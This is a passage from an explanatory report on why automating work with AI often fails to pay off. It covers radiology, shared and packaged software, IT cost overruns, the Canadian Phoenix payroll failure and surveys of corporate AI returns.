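Feigenbaum and Gross think AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly is unlikely to be the main reason it automated slowly, because regulators let the company use capital spending to justify higher prices. State-run services also took decades to replace their manual exchanges, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. The 90 years it took in the US is a poor forecast for AI, though, because a supplier can deliver software to a small town without putting up a building.

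### Radiologists and their images

Radiology has both plentiful data and well-paid work to replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five or perhaps ten years. US regulators have since authorised hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but US hospitals still struggled to fill radiologists' posts in 2025.

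One explanation is that the data are less plentiful than they look. Svanberg and colleagues note that a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound images, although the US occupational database groups the two together. Rare conditions produce few images, and Ng adds that a seven-year-old X-ray machine produces different data from a new one. So hundreds of approved tools can still leave large gaps, and a hospital has to choose, connect and check each tool it buys.

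The difference between a task and a job matters at least as much. Radiologists read images, but they also advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's time and AI cuts that time by a third. A department with five radiologists would save five-sixths of one post, which isn't enough to manage with one fewer radiologist. If the number of scans is growing, the hospital will probably use the time to read more of them.

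Svanberg and colleagues cite evidence that AI already reads some scans better than people do, so inaccuracy alone can't explain the continued demand for radiologists. Legal responsibility and hospitals' caution may also play a part. Radiology shows that plentiful images don't guarantee fewer jobs, but it is weak evidence that a lack of the right images protects those jobs.

### The cost of sharing

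An employer with too little work to justify its own system could share one with other employers. But Li and colleagues' high estimates for shared systems leave out the cost of finding customers and moving them onto the same system.

Svanberg and colleagues cite a sales blogger's figure that sellers of business technology may close as few as 20% of their deals. If each attempt costs $15,000 in staff time, a seller with that success rate spends an average of $75,000 to win one customer. The bakery with five bakers would save only about $65,000 over five years, so selling to it would lose money even if the system cost nothing to build or run.

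Large employers are worth a vendor's visit, but they are also the most able to build their own systems. Small firms depend on products they can find, buy and set up without much help. Microsoft's ready-made invoice model is close to such a product. A camera system for spotting spoiled ingredients is not, because somebody has to install it in each bakery and check that it works there.

Svanberg and colleagues estimated how quickly sharing might spread by simulating systems that start with one firm's work and reach 5%, 10% or 20% more each year. Much more vision work becomes worth automating within a decade at 20% growth, but this takes decades at 5%. The bare-bones system would need to handle about 11 times the small bakery's work to be justified, which would take 13 years at 20% growth and 49 years at 5%. These growth rates are assumptions, and a service that customers can sign up for online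 may grow much faster.

Private data are another obstacle. The firms that do the work have the best training examples, but they may not want to release them because invoices show what a firm pays its suppliers and hospital records describe patients. Casado and Bornstein found that whether a problem counts as local often depends on how much data the developer can obtain. Two hospitals with similar patients may need separate models because neither can share its records.

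Firms sometimes agree to pool data, as in a self-driving collaboration around the chip company Nvidia that Svanberg and colleagues mention. They have less need to do this when a general model can perform the task with only a few examples in its instructions. A firm using such a model has to trust the supplier with the documents it sends, but it doesn't have to share them with competitors.

### Packages that become custom systems

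Packaged software, like a shared service, spreads its cost over many buyers, as long as they use it with few changes. This is hard with business-management packages, often called enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems. They combine accounting, purchasing, stock and often payroll, so they affect many of a firm's procedures, and buyers often pay to change the software instead of their procedures.

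Suppose a package costs $50 million to develop and 5,000 firms buy it, so each firm's share is $10,000. If one firm orders $500,000 of changes, 98% of its spending goes to work whose cost no other firm shares. Doubling the number of customers would save it only $5,000. Maintaining the package also becomes more like maintaining a custom system, because each new version may break the firm's changes.

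In 2018 the German supermarket chain Lidl abandoned a system based on a package from the software company SAP, after about seven years of work and a reported cost of around €500 million. Lidl valued its stock at purchase prices, while SAP's retail package used selling prices. According to press accounts, Lidl had the software adapted instead of changing its own practice. A project of that size can fail for many reasons, so this difference in stock valuation probably explains only part of the loss.

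Customising one software package can also make it more expensive to add another system later. Most hospitals buy their record software from a supplier, yet Ng found that every hospital codes its records differently. A company that sells an AI tool to hospitals may therefore have to adapt it for each one, even if they all use the same record software.

Ng thinks some of this variety can't be removed, since a car-parts factory and a sweet factory will never take the same pictures. Office procedures are easier to change. A firm with five clerks can often adopt a software package's way of approving invoices after a short meeting, while a company with 50 offices may need months to agree on a single procedure. Small firms, which have the least money for custom software, may therefore also find it easiest to do without.

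## Cost overruns in large software projects, and the Phoenix payroll case

The break-even calculations so far are based on a price for building the system that is known in advance. In practice a firm has only an estimate, and some estimates are wrong by a factor of five or more. Even a large employer with plenty of work for a system to do can lose money this way. Canada's federal government had 290,000 people to pay when it replaced its 40-year-old payroll system, and the new system cost more to run than the old one.

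### Why the average misleads

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, compared the budgets of 1,471 IT projects with their final costs. The average overrun was 27%, but one in six projects overran by an average of 200%, which means they cost about three times their budgets. If the 27% is a simple average, those projects added 33 percentage points to it, and the other five-sixths must have averaged about 8% under budget. A 27% reserve would have been more than most projects needed and far too small for the ones in trouble.

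The loss can also be much larger than the price of the software. The clothing company Levi Strauss budgeted less than $5 million to replace its separate national computer systems with a single package. During the switch it couldn't fill orders and had to close its three US distribution centres for a week. In 2008 it took a $192.5 million charge.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) later covered 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014, about half of them from US government agencies. Estimated and actual costs were available for 4,677. The median project cost as much as estimated, but the mean cost was 1.8 times the estimate. Half of the estimates were below about $700,000, so the data include many systems as small as those in the MIT studies.

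In this sample, 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than twice the estimate. (The paper gives 26.5%, apparently as a share of only the projects that went over budget.) The researchers found that these cases fit a power law, a pattern in which extreme values become rarer only slowly. On their main estimate, the share of projects that cost more than x times their budget is roughly:

11% × (2 / x)^1.3, for x above 2

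Each doubling of x cuts the share by about 60%, from 11% at twice the budget to 4% at four times and just under 2% at eight times. Adult height, by contrast, is close to normally distributed, and nobody is twice as tall as the average. The formula implies that about one in 57 projects will reach eight times its budget, an outcome that a manager who expects overruns to be distributed like heights will treat as practically impossible.

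The formula also implies that projects that exceed twice their budget cost 8.7 times their budget on average. They account for about half of the overall mean of 1.8 times budget, and the remaining projects cost very close to what was budgeted.

The researchers found even more projects above ten times the budget than the formula predicts. When they fitted the curve only to the more extreme cases, it sometimes had no finite mean, so the average would keep rising as they added projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), a later paper by Flyvbjerg and others, compared 23 types of project and found this only for IT. Percival, who summarised the paper in a newsletter, reports that 41% of its 5,360 IT projects went over budget. About 18% went over by more than half, and those overran by an average of 453%.

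### What a small chance of disaster does to a saving

Suppose a firm plans to spend $1,765,000 building the full system from the 2024 MIT study, to replace $800,000 of labour a year. The saving is well above the break-even figure of $631,000 a year, and over five years the firm would gain $768,000 in present value. Now suppose the build has an 18% chance of overrunning its budget by 453% and otherwise comes in on budget.

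| What the firm does if costs run away | Result on budget (82%) | Result if costs run away (18%) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes at any price | +$768,000 | −$7,228,000 | −$671,000 |
| Stops after spending twice the budget | +$768,000 | −$3,530,000 | −$6,000 |
| Stops when the budget runs out | +$768,000 | −$1,765,000 | +$312,000 |

A firm that always finishes its project loses $671,000 on average, even though it has an 82% chance of making a profit. To make up for the risk, it would have to replace about $948,000 of labour a year, 50% more than the original break-even figure.

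Stopping early helps a lot, but it is harder than it looks in the table. When the budget runs out, the firm doesn't know whether the project needs another 5% or 400%, so a strict rule of stopping at that point would also end some projects that were nearly finished.

The result depends heavily on the size of the worst overruns. With the 2011 figures (a one-in-six chance of a 200% overrun), the firm would still gain about $180,000 on average. *Overspend?* (2013), on IT in the public sector, gives a similar chance, 18%, but a typical overrun of only 130% in such cases. The papers may define extreme cases differently. Still, if the distribution has such a long tail, a few new projects can change the average a lot, so a firm shouldn't put much trust in any single estimate of it.

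Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that a company ask whether it could survive if its largest technology project ran 400% over budget and brought only 25–50% of the expected benefits.

### How good the data are

Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached for the 2022 study provided data, though some were suppliers with records from many clients. The study also leaves out cancelled projects. The researchers think both gaps make IT look safer than it is, because organisations that keep good records probably manage their projects better, and cancelled projects usually had serious problems. In *How to identify risky IT projects*, Jørgensen estimates that 10–20% of IT projects are never completed or bring little or no benefit.

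A more serious problem is that outsiders can't easily check the data. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, cites another researcher's complaint that Flyvbjerg's databases don't appear to be openly available, and argues that conclusions from unverified data are hard to rely on. Chapman used public records of 138 English road schemes and found a typical overrun of 2.4%. His criticism applies to Flyvbjerg's work in general rather than the IT sample, and his own figures are for roads, not software. About half of the 2022 sample came from freedom-of-information requests to US agencies, which other researchers could repeat. Bias towards bad news is unlikely to explain the finding that the typical IT project roughly meets its budget, but the exact shape of the tail is much less certain.

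The 2022 paper's explanation for the tail is weaker than its data. The researchers suggest that a problem in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. They simulated projects with 300 components, one of which had links to 75 others, and let an overrun in one random component spread undiminished along the links. The simulated totals also fitted a power law. But the researchers had built both the highly connected components and single overruns of up to 280 times the planned cost into the simulation, so it shows only that this mechanism could produce a power law.

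If they are right, an invoice reader connected to one accounting package is a safer project than a payroll system connected to the personnel records of 101 organisations. The 2025 paper suggests that custom design is another cause and that standard modules could be a remedy.

### The plan for Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government began replacing its old payroll system with what became Phoenix. It also decided to move the pay staff of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The two projects had a combined budget of C$310 million, including C$155 million for the software, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018).

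The government expected to save about C$70 million a year from the 2016–17 financial year. At that rate, the initiative would have paid for itself in 4.4 years, ignoring interest. Since it took seven years to complete, the government would have recovered its money about 11 years after the initiative began.

Most of the saving depended on employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay, answer employees' questions and correct errors. The plan was to replace about 1,200 adviser posts with 550 posts in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. Another 55 departments and agencies would use Phoenix but keep their own advisers, about 800 in all.

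Before the change, an adviser handled the pay of 184 employees on average. The plan assumed this would rise to 200 after the move to Miramichi and 400 once Phoenix was running.

### What the executives cut

The government chose PeopleSoft, a commercial package, and hired IBM to customise it. In spring 2012 IBM estimated that the software would cost C$274 million, 77% more than the C$155 million the Treasury Board had approved three years earlier.

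An early budget can distort even an expert's judgement. Jørgensen describes an experiment in which experienced developers estimated the work for the same piece of software. Some heard that the client, who knew very little about it, thought 50 hours was reasonable. Their estimates averaged 99 hours, compared with 456 hours for those who heard no figure. IBM's estimate for Phoenix was well above the approved budget, so the government had a warning.

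Executives at Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget rather than ask for more money. They removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of some pay for employees who temporarily fill a more senior post. They also assigned fewer people to the project and shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two, but they did not recalculate the expected savings.

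The auditors later reviewed 111 of the 984 functions that advisers needed at launch. Thirty were missing. About 16 of the other 81 had failed testing, and the department hadn't retested them.

Nobody tested Phoenix as a whole. The department had planned a pilot with one department, but in June 2015 the executives cancelled it because Phoenix had major defects and they had no time to reschedule without delaying the launch.

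A project like this can look successful in a study of cost overruns. Executives can stay within budget by removing functions, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues exclude maintenance and operating costs, so years of repairs after launch would not count as overruns. Some projects that met their budgets in such studies may have delivered much less than their sponsors paid for.

### Too few advisers

The government moved pay work to Miramichi between May 2012 and early 2016, and Phoenix went live only at the end of that period. Many experienced advisers chose not to move, so the pay centre there hired newcomers. By July 2015 an adviser there could handle only about 150 employees' files, fewer than before the move. The 460 advisers could manage about 69,000 files but already had 92,000, and the executives went ahead with plans to give them another 92,000.

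If each adviser handles 150 files, 184,000 employees need about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of posts the government had planned to eliminate. The expected saving therefore depended on Phoenix more than doubling each adviser's output, and no pilot had tested whether it could.

On February 11, 2016, the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay employees accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system in parallel. Phoenix went live 13 days later at 34 departments and agencies, and the other 67 followed in April.

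About 30% of employees had errors in their pay on April 6, 2016, and 51% did a year later. By June 2017, more than 494,500 pay requests were pending, and the outstanding errors totaled more than C$520 million. The Auditor General of Canada called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

### Counting the cost

In July 2018 the Canadian Senate's national finance committee warned that fixing Phoenix's pay problems could cost C$2.2 billion by 2023, about 31 times the annual savings the government had expected. The government is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, a commercial system for both pay and personnel records. A preliminary estimate from March 2025 puts the cost at more than C$4.2 billion, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026).

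| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| C$310 million | Original budget for the Phoenix software and the move to Miramichi |
| C$520 million | Pay errors outstanding in June 2017, both overpayments and underpayments |
| C$2.2 billion | Senate committee's 2018 estimate for fixing the pay problems by 2023 |
| C$4.2 billion | Preliminary estimate for Dayforce, without departments' own costs of moving to it |

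The sum of these amounts is not the cost of Phoenix. The C$520 million is not a cost in the same sense, because the government can recover overpayments and owed the underpaid employees their money anyway. If the Senate's figure includes early work on a replacement, it may overlap with the Dayforce estimate. Dayforce will also do more than Phoenix, since it is due to replace 30 separate personnel systems.

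The C$4.2 billion estimate could change a lot. By September 2025 the department had approval to spend only C$565.9 million of it, to configure and test Dayforce over two years. The department had no plans to measure whether Dayforce would make pay cheaper to process, so nobody can calculate a payback period as the government did for Phoenix. If Dayforce saved the same C$70 million a year, it would take 60 years to pay for itself. The government has other reasons to buy Dayforce, since the supplier may stop supporting Phoenix as early as 2036 and employees still have to be paid.

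The errors have continued too. On September 30, 2025, the Miramichi centre had a backlog of 233,653 pay transactions affecting 133,619 employees, and two-thirds of them were more than a year old. The backlog was 43% smaller than in April 2023. At its mid-2025 pace, the centre could clear the backlog by about spring 2027, but the oldest cases may well take the longest to resolve.

In the 2024–25 financial year, 29% of employees had an error in their basic pay or their pay for temporarily filling a more senior post. About two-thirds of the errors in the transactions auditors checked came from data entry, and about a third from delays. These errors arise partly because Phoenix automated the calculation of pay, but people still do much of the surrounding work. An employee or manager sends a form to Miramichi by email, post or fax, and an adviser then types more data into Phoenix.

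### Pay rules that still need custom software

Canada's public service has many pay rules of its own, and Phoenix needed customisation and manual workarounds to apply them. A consulting firm that studied the failure concluded that the government should have simplified the rules before it changed the software.

The government has made slow progress on simplifying its pay rules. In 2018 it agreed simpler rules for retroactive pay with the unions. In 2022 it identified four more areas to simplify, including pay on promotion and payment for unused leave. By September 2025 it had made a proposal on only one, a ten-day condition for some allowances, and had not reached agreement on any.

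The department has therefore ordered three custom additions to Dayforce so that it can apply the existing rules. They will cost about C$4 million a year, or C$40 million over ten years, which is about 1% of the preliminary estimate for the whole project. The indirect costs could be much higher, because each unusual rule is one more thing to test, explain to staff and check after every update. If Dayforce can't handle a rule, advisers will have to work around it by hand, as they do with Phoenix.

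Simplifying the pay rules can also cost money, because many are in union agreements and employees who would lose an allowance may want something in return. The government has had more success with office procedures. By September 2025, it had designed standard versions of 191 of the 250 personnel and pay processes that have to fit Dayforce.

In January 2026 the department brought forward the deadline for moving everyone to Dayforce from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost of running two systems for so long. The auditors warn that this may leave less time for testing, training and clearing the backlog. The plan is still more cautious than the one for Phoenix. Three organisations are due to switch first, in 2027, and Phoenix will keep running until every organisation has moved.

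### A large replacement that went well

Flyvbjerg and Budzier describe a project at Emirates Bank in Dubai that went much better. In 2006 the bank decided to replace parts of its core banking system, which is at least as hard to interrupt as a payroll. A year into the work, it announced a merger with another bank, which doubled the project's size. All branches, cash machines, call centres and online services had to switch at the same time. The bank finished in November 2009, 7% behind schedule and 18% over the original estimate.

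Like the Phoenix team, the bank's managers held to a schedule, launched on a large scale and resisted additions to the project. But they also divided the work into separate modules, kept the same people on the team, included experts from both banks and judged every activity by whether it made the system ready to go live. The Phoenix executives kept to their budget and schedule by removing functions and tests, and largely left out the departments whose staff knew the pay rules.

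One success chosen after the fact can't prove which of these methods mattered. The account also includes nothing about whether the new system saved the bank any salaries.

### How much of the failure was due to automation

The Canadian government would have needed to replace its 40-year-old payroll software even if it had kept every adviser. It would therefore have spent much of the C$310 million anyway, and a fair test of the decision to cut jobs would exclude that part.

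Poor management also caused much of the damage. The executives had warnings from their own tests, from departments and from Gartner, but no independent body could stop the launch. Phoenix is therefore weak evidence that a well-run payroll project of the same size would fail.

The government cut the advisers first, and pay requests were already piling up in Miramichi before Phoenix arrived, so the staffing plan was failing even with the old software. If the government had kept all 1,200 advisers until two years after the launch, it would have given up about C$140 million in expected savings, some 6% of the Senate committee's C$2.2 billion estimate. Phoenix would still have made mistakes, but staff who knew how to correct them would have been there.

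## What companies report about returns on AI projects

Few projects will fail on the scale that Phoenix did, so an ordinary firm can't use it to estimate how likely its own system is to pay for itself. Surveys of many companies should be more useful, but the "failure rates" they report for AI range from less than half to 95%, in large part because they define failure differently.

### Five meanings of failure

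A headline about a failed AI project may refer to any of several outcomes. The firm may have ended a pilot (a small trial) and gone no further, or abandoned the project after starting the full build. It may have put the system to work and found no profit, sometimes because nobody measured it. It may also have made a profit that fell short of its target, or lost money.

Suppose 100 firms each run one AI pilot. Fifty stop there, and ten abandon the project during the full build. Of the 40 systems that go into use, 12 reach their profit target, eight make a smaller profit, six lose money, and nobody measures the other 14. (All these numbers are invented.)

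| Definition of failure | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm stopped after the pilot | 50 of 100 pilots | 50% |
| The firm abandoned the full build | 10 of 50 builds | 20% |
| The firm has measured no profit | 80 of 100 pilots | 80% |
| The project has not reached its profit target | 88 of 100 pilots | 88% |
| A system in use lost money | 6 of 26 measured systems | 23% |

If a survey of 100 firms found that 80% had no measured profit from AI, adding 100 firms that had never tried it would raise that share to 90%.

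Some of these failures save money. If a firm learns from a $50,000 pilot that it can't use a system, it avoids spending $1,765,000 on the full version.

Real surveys show the same spread. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the technology advisory company ISG, found that 31% of the AI uses it studied were in full production. One in four initiatives achieved the expected return on growth, and half achieved the expected efficiency. A journalist could report a failure rate of 69%, 75% or 50%. The 69% is the least convincing, because the share in production had doubled in a year and many of the remaining projects were probably unfinished.

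Few surveys ask about losses. In Thoughtworks' *Scaling GenAI with confidence*, 43% of businesses reported a negative return and 40% a positive one. But even a good investment shows a loss at first. A firm that used the full MIT system to replace $800,000 of labour a year would come out ahead over five years, but its managers would correctly report a negative return until it recovered its money in the fourth year.

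TechTarget reports that in June 2025 Gartner predicted companies would cancel over 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. Nobody can check that forecast yet, and some of the cancellations may save money.

### The claim that 95% of organisations saw no return

The most famous failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a project at MIT that develops ways for AI agents to work together. It drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, survey answers from 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of over 300 public AI projects.

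The 95% appears to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tools:

| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific AI, custom or bought | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% includes every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. Most of them had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they had no project that could fail. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) points out that 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, so the success rate among those that tried was about 25%.

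The report also defines success in more than one way. A note to the chart counts a project as successful only if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The appendix requires only use beyond the pilot stage, with measurable indicators. The summary describes the successful 5% as pilots "extracting millions in value". An invoice reader that saves $200,000 a year would meet the second definition and might meet the first, but it would not meet the third.

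The time window is also a problem, because Challapally and colleagues measured returns six months after the pilot but found that large firms took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation. Many large firms would therefore have reached the six-month mark before their systems were fully in use. The researchers acknowledge that six months may be too short, and the J-curve is another reason to expect returns to arrive late.

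The figures come from interviews with only 52 organisations, so the 5% that succeeded amount to two or three. The organisations were not a random sample. Even if they had been, three successes in 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

Wiblin also objects that the report doesn't disclose its researchers' conflict of interest, since they develop or sell the kind of AI agents it recommends as the remedy. He is right about the denominator, but his conclusion that a quarter of custom projects quickly turned a profit goes too far. An executive's remark about productivity was enough for a project to count, even if it made no money. His 25% is also based on about three organisations out of ten, so it is even less certain than the original figure.

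The report is still weak evidence that task-specific tools were hard to put into use in early 2025. Participants rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common obstacle, ahead of the quality of the models' output. The researchers published no project costs to compare with savings, so their results don't show whether the failed projects were too small to break even.

### Tools that firms buy and tools they build

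*The GenAI Divide* is also the source of a popular rule that firms should buy AI rather than build it. It reports that partnerships with outside suppliers reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools firms built themselves.

These figures may be shares of the tools in use rather than success rates. A table in the report gives nearly the same percentages, 66% and 33%, under the heading "% of Deployments", which suggests that two-thirds of the tools in use came from outside. The researchers admit that they lack precise data on how many projects of each kind firms started, which they would need to calculate a success rate. They saw far more internal projects than purchases, so if the figures are shares of deployments, purchases succeeded more than twice as often as internal builds. But if there were only about three successes, two purchases and one internal build would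 produce the same percentages.

The comparison doesn't separate custom systems from packaged ones either. The report counts tools that a firm develops with a supplier as "bought", and describes the successful ones as customised. A firm that pays OpenAI's engineers to build a system for it alone would therefore count as a buyer, though it would bear nearly all the fixed cost.

The report advises buyers to demand deep customisation, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that tools needing extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage, while successful ones took little work to set up. One corporate lawyer still preferred ChatGPT for drafting after her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, though for sensitive contracts she wanted a system that would remember clients' preferences. At $20 a month per person, $50,000 would pay for a year of a general-purpose tool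 for about 208 people.

A fairer comparison would follow firms of similar size doing the same task, and record both what they spent and whether they put the tool into use. Neither this report nor the larger surveys make this comparison.

### RAND's interviews and the 80% figure

Another common claim is that 80% of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other technology projects. People often attribute this figure to the research organisation RAND, but ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* attributes it to earlier research that RAND cited. For its own study, published in 2024, RAND interviewed 65 AI experts about why projects fail. These interviews can't produce a failure rate, because nobody chose the projects at random or counted the successful ones.

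RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* sorts the causes in industry into five groups: decisions by leaders, decisions by technical staff, poor data, too little investment in infrastructure, and technology that wasn't ready for the problem. Leaders, for example, often weren't prepared for the time and cost of acquiring and cleaning their organisation's data. This work is also one of the building costs that are easiest to leave out of a budget.

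The emphasis on leaders may partly reflect who answered. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that the sample was small and consisted mostly of engineers who weren't managers. Engineers see the consequences of their managers' bad decisions more clearly than the reasons for them, and executives answering the same questions might have blamed the engineers.

Successful projects may also have had messy data and impatient leaders, so researchers can't identify the causes of failure from interviews about failure alone. They would have to compare failed projects with successful ones. RAND's advice that leaders commit each team to one problem for at least a year is sensible, but it is expert judgement that nobody has tested on these projects.

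### What 6,000 executives reported

Much better evidence comes from central banks and universities that survey the same firms regularly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives came from existing panels, most of which are run by central banks. The US and UK panels don't pay executives to take part, and staff verify their identities, which helps keep out impostors.

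The executives estimated how AI had affected employment and sales per employee at their firms over the past three years. They chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%.

| | US | UK | Germany | Australia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 69% |
| No effect on productivity so far | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| No effect on employment so far | 89% | 89% | 95% | 81% | Over 90% |
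| Expected rise in productivity in the next three years | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The researchers averaged the answers by giving each category a value, such as 2.5% for a small rise. They estimated from these rough averages that AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years and left employment essentially unchanged.

The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect was a user, about one in six users saw a change in productivity (11% divided by 69%). Many of the others may use AI very little, since a firm counts as a user whether it has automated its accounts office or only drafts emails with a chatbot.

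The survey could also miss a profitable custom system. In a firm with 500 employees, the 3.3 workers that the bare-bones MIT system must replace are 0.7% of the workforce. An executive who had cut four jobs might reasonably answer that AI had no effect. The survey is better at ruling out large effects. If firms had commonly used AI to replace 10% of their staff by the start of 2026, far more than one in ten executives would have noticed.

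Fortune's *Why most companies are failing at artificial intelligence* (2019) described similar results from a survey of nearly 2,500 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group. Seven in ten companies reported little or no impact from AI so far, and 40% of companies with significant AI investments had seen no business gains. The technology was much less capable then, so similar percentages seven years apart don't mean that nothing has changed.

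Executives expect larger effects over the next three years. They predict that AI will cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. In early 2025, UK firms expected a fall of 0.8%, and by the end of the year they expected 1.4%. They expect about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which is consistent with US payroll records that show weak hiring of young workers. US employees, by contrast, expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

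These executives have been good at predicting their companies' sales and employment a year ahead. That is a reason to take their forecasts seriously, but the effect of a fast-changing technology over three years is much harder to predict.

### Workers' reports from 2026

The most recent large survey asked workers about their AI use. The European Central Bank conducted it in the euro area in June 2026 and published the results on November 27. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that 44% of employed respondents used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily.

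EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) reports that 56% of those who used AI at work said they completed more work, and 47% said AI improved quality. Workers whose output had not risen gave the extra time they spent on reviews as the most common reason. This supports the earlier calculations, in which checking, rather than computing, used up most of the saving.

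The Danish study of chatbot users showed that a worker who completes more work doesn't necessarily make the employer more money. So these results don't contradict the executives' answers, which also came several months earlier.

### Which firms use AI

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau's figure for December 2025 was 18% of businesses, while the executive survey found 78% of US firms at about the same time. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, though most were still experimenting or running pilots. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such differences to timing, question wording and who responds.

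The surveys agree more about company size, with larger companies more likely to use AI. Census data for February 2024 showed that 5% of businesses used AI, or 9% when weighted by number of employees. The average business that used AI was therefore nearly twice as large as the average business overall. In the UK panel, larger firms were more likely to use AI even after adjusting for industry, productivity, pay and the age of the directors. Executives at larger firms also expected AI to cut more jobs.

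The break-even calculation predicts that larger firms are more likely to use AI, but this would probably be true even without any fixed cost. A large firm has more departments, and a survey counts it as a user if any of them uses AI. If each department independently had a 10% chance of using AI, a firm with one department would have a 10% chance of being a user and a firm with ten would have a 65% chance. Testing the prediction would require adoption figures for custom systems alone, which none of these surveys provides.

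### Labour savings and other gains

The executive survey measures employment and productivity separately, which most business surveys don't. But both measures can miss important savings on outsourced labour. If a firm cancels a contract with an outside call centre, its costs fall, but its sales, number of employees and sales per employee stay the same.

*The GenAI Divide* suggests that such savings matter, because the best results it describes came from cutting outside spending, including $2–10 million a year on contractors for customer service and document processing. A handful of firms, which Challapally and colleagues chose as successes, reported these results in interviews. But the $2–10 million is 3 to 16 times what the full MIT system must replace each year, and Klarna's saving also came from contractors.

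The report is less clear about job cuts among the firms' own staff. It describes gains "without material workforce reduction", but elsewhere reports job losses of 5–20% in customer support and administrative processing at these firms.

Data from AI suppliers show how firms use AI models but not what the firms gain. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface followed automation patterns, in which the customer mostly hands over a whole task, compared with about 50% for people using its chat product. Firms that connect a model to their own software have done some custom work. They keep paying, which suggests they value the result but doesn't show whether they employ fewer people.

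According to *State of AI Report 2026*, a summary by the software supplier Kanerika, 6% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey were "high performers" that attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI, the same share as in 2025. The other 94% can include companies whose AI projects succeeded. A company with $1 billion in operating profit would need to gain $50 million from AI to qualify, and a custom system that saved it $1 million a year would account for only 0.1% of that profit. The measure also combines savings on salaries with every other source of profit.

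### What successful projects have in common

Consultancies usually try to explain success by comparing their best clients or respondents with the rest. Kanerika reports that nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned how they work, and that they were 3.3 times as likely as others to intend to transform their business with AI. BCG's *From GenAI Ambition to Enterprise Value* says leading companies start with a few focused uses, measure the results and hold someone responsible for them. About 73% of their staff still used the tools after six months, compared with 36% at the median company.

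Some of these differences could be results of success rather than causes. People keep using a tool that works, so high usage may only be a sign that the firm chose well. Firms that measure their returns are more likely to report one, if only because a firm that doesn't measure its return can't report it. Consultancies sell help with redesigning work, so they have an interest in finding that it matters.

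Good management could produce both the habits and the profits. In the UK panel, firms with higher output per employee were more likely to use AI. AI probably caused little of that advantage, since executives credited it with raising productivity by less than 0.3% on average. More productive firms seem to adopt AI sooner, and they would probably earn better returns on many other investments too.

The advice to choose high-volume, repetitive work has stronger support because it follows from the fixed cost and doesn't depend on comparing well-run firms with badly run ones. The same reasoning supports choosing tools that need little setup.

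Comparing projects within one company can also remove much of the effect of differences in general management. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* describes an in-house team that succeeded with one AI project and failed with another. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies such projects at Stanford, thinks the trouble starts very early, when developers first deal with the employees whose work they hope to improve. Two projects are too few to prove this, but a firm can cheaply have the developers spend time with its clerks before paying for a build.

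## Whether general models and AI-written code remove the problem

Most of the building costs cited so far are for systems that engineers wrote by hand. AI agents can now write large programs in days, which may have made custom systems cheap enough for small employers.

General models and AI-written code might remove the problem by lowering the fixed costs of automation. The developer of a general model pays to train it once and spreads the cost over all its users. A firm that used to need thousands of labelled examples can give the model written instructions instead. An AI coding agent could then write the remaining software, such as the code that takes invoices from an inbox and enters the figures in the accounts. A bookkeeper could describe a chore in plain language, try the result and ask for changes. If agents also repaired the software and looked for more chores to automate, nearly every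 fixed cost would shrink, and it would be worth automating even an unusual monthly report that only one clerk prepares.

### What AI-written code costs

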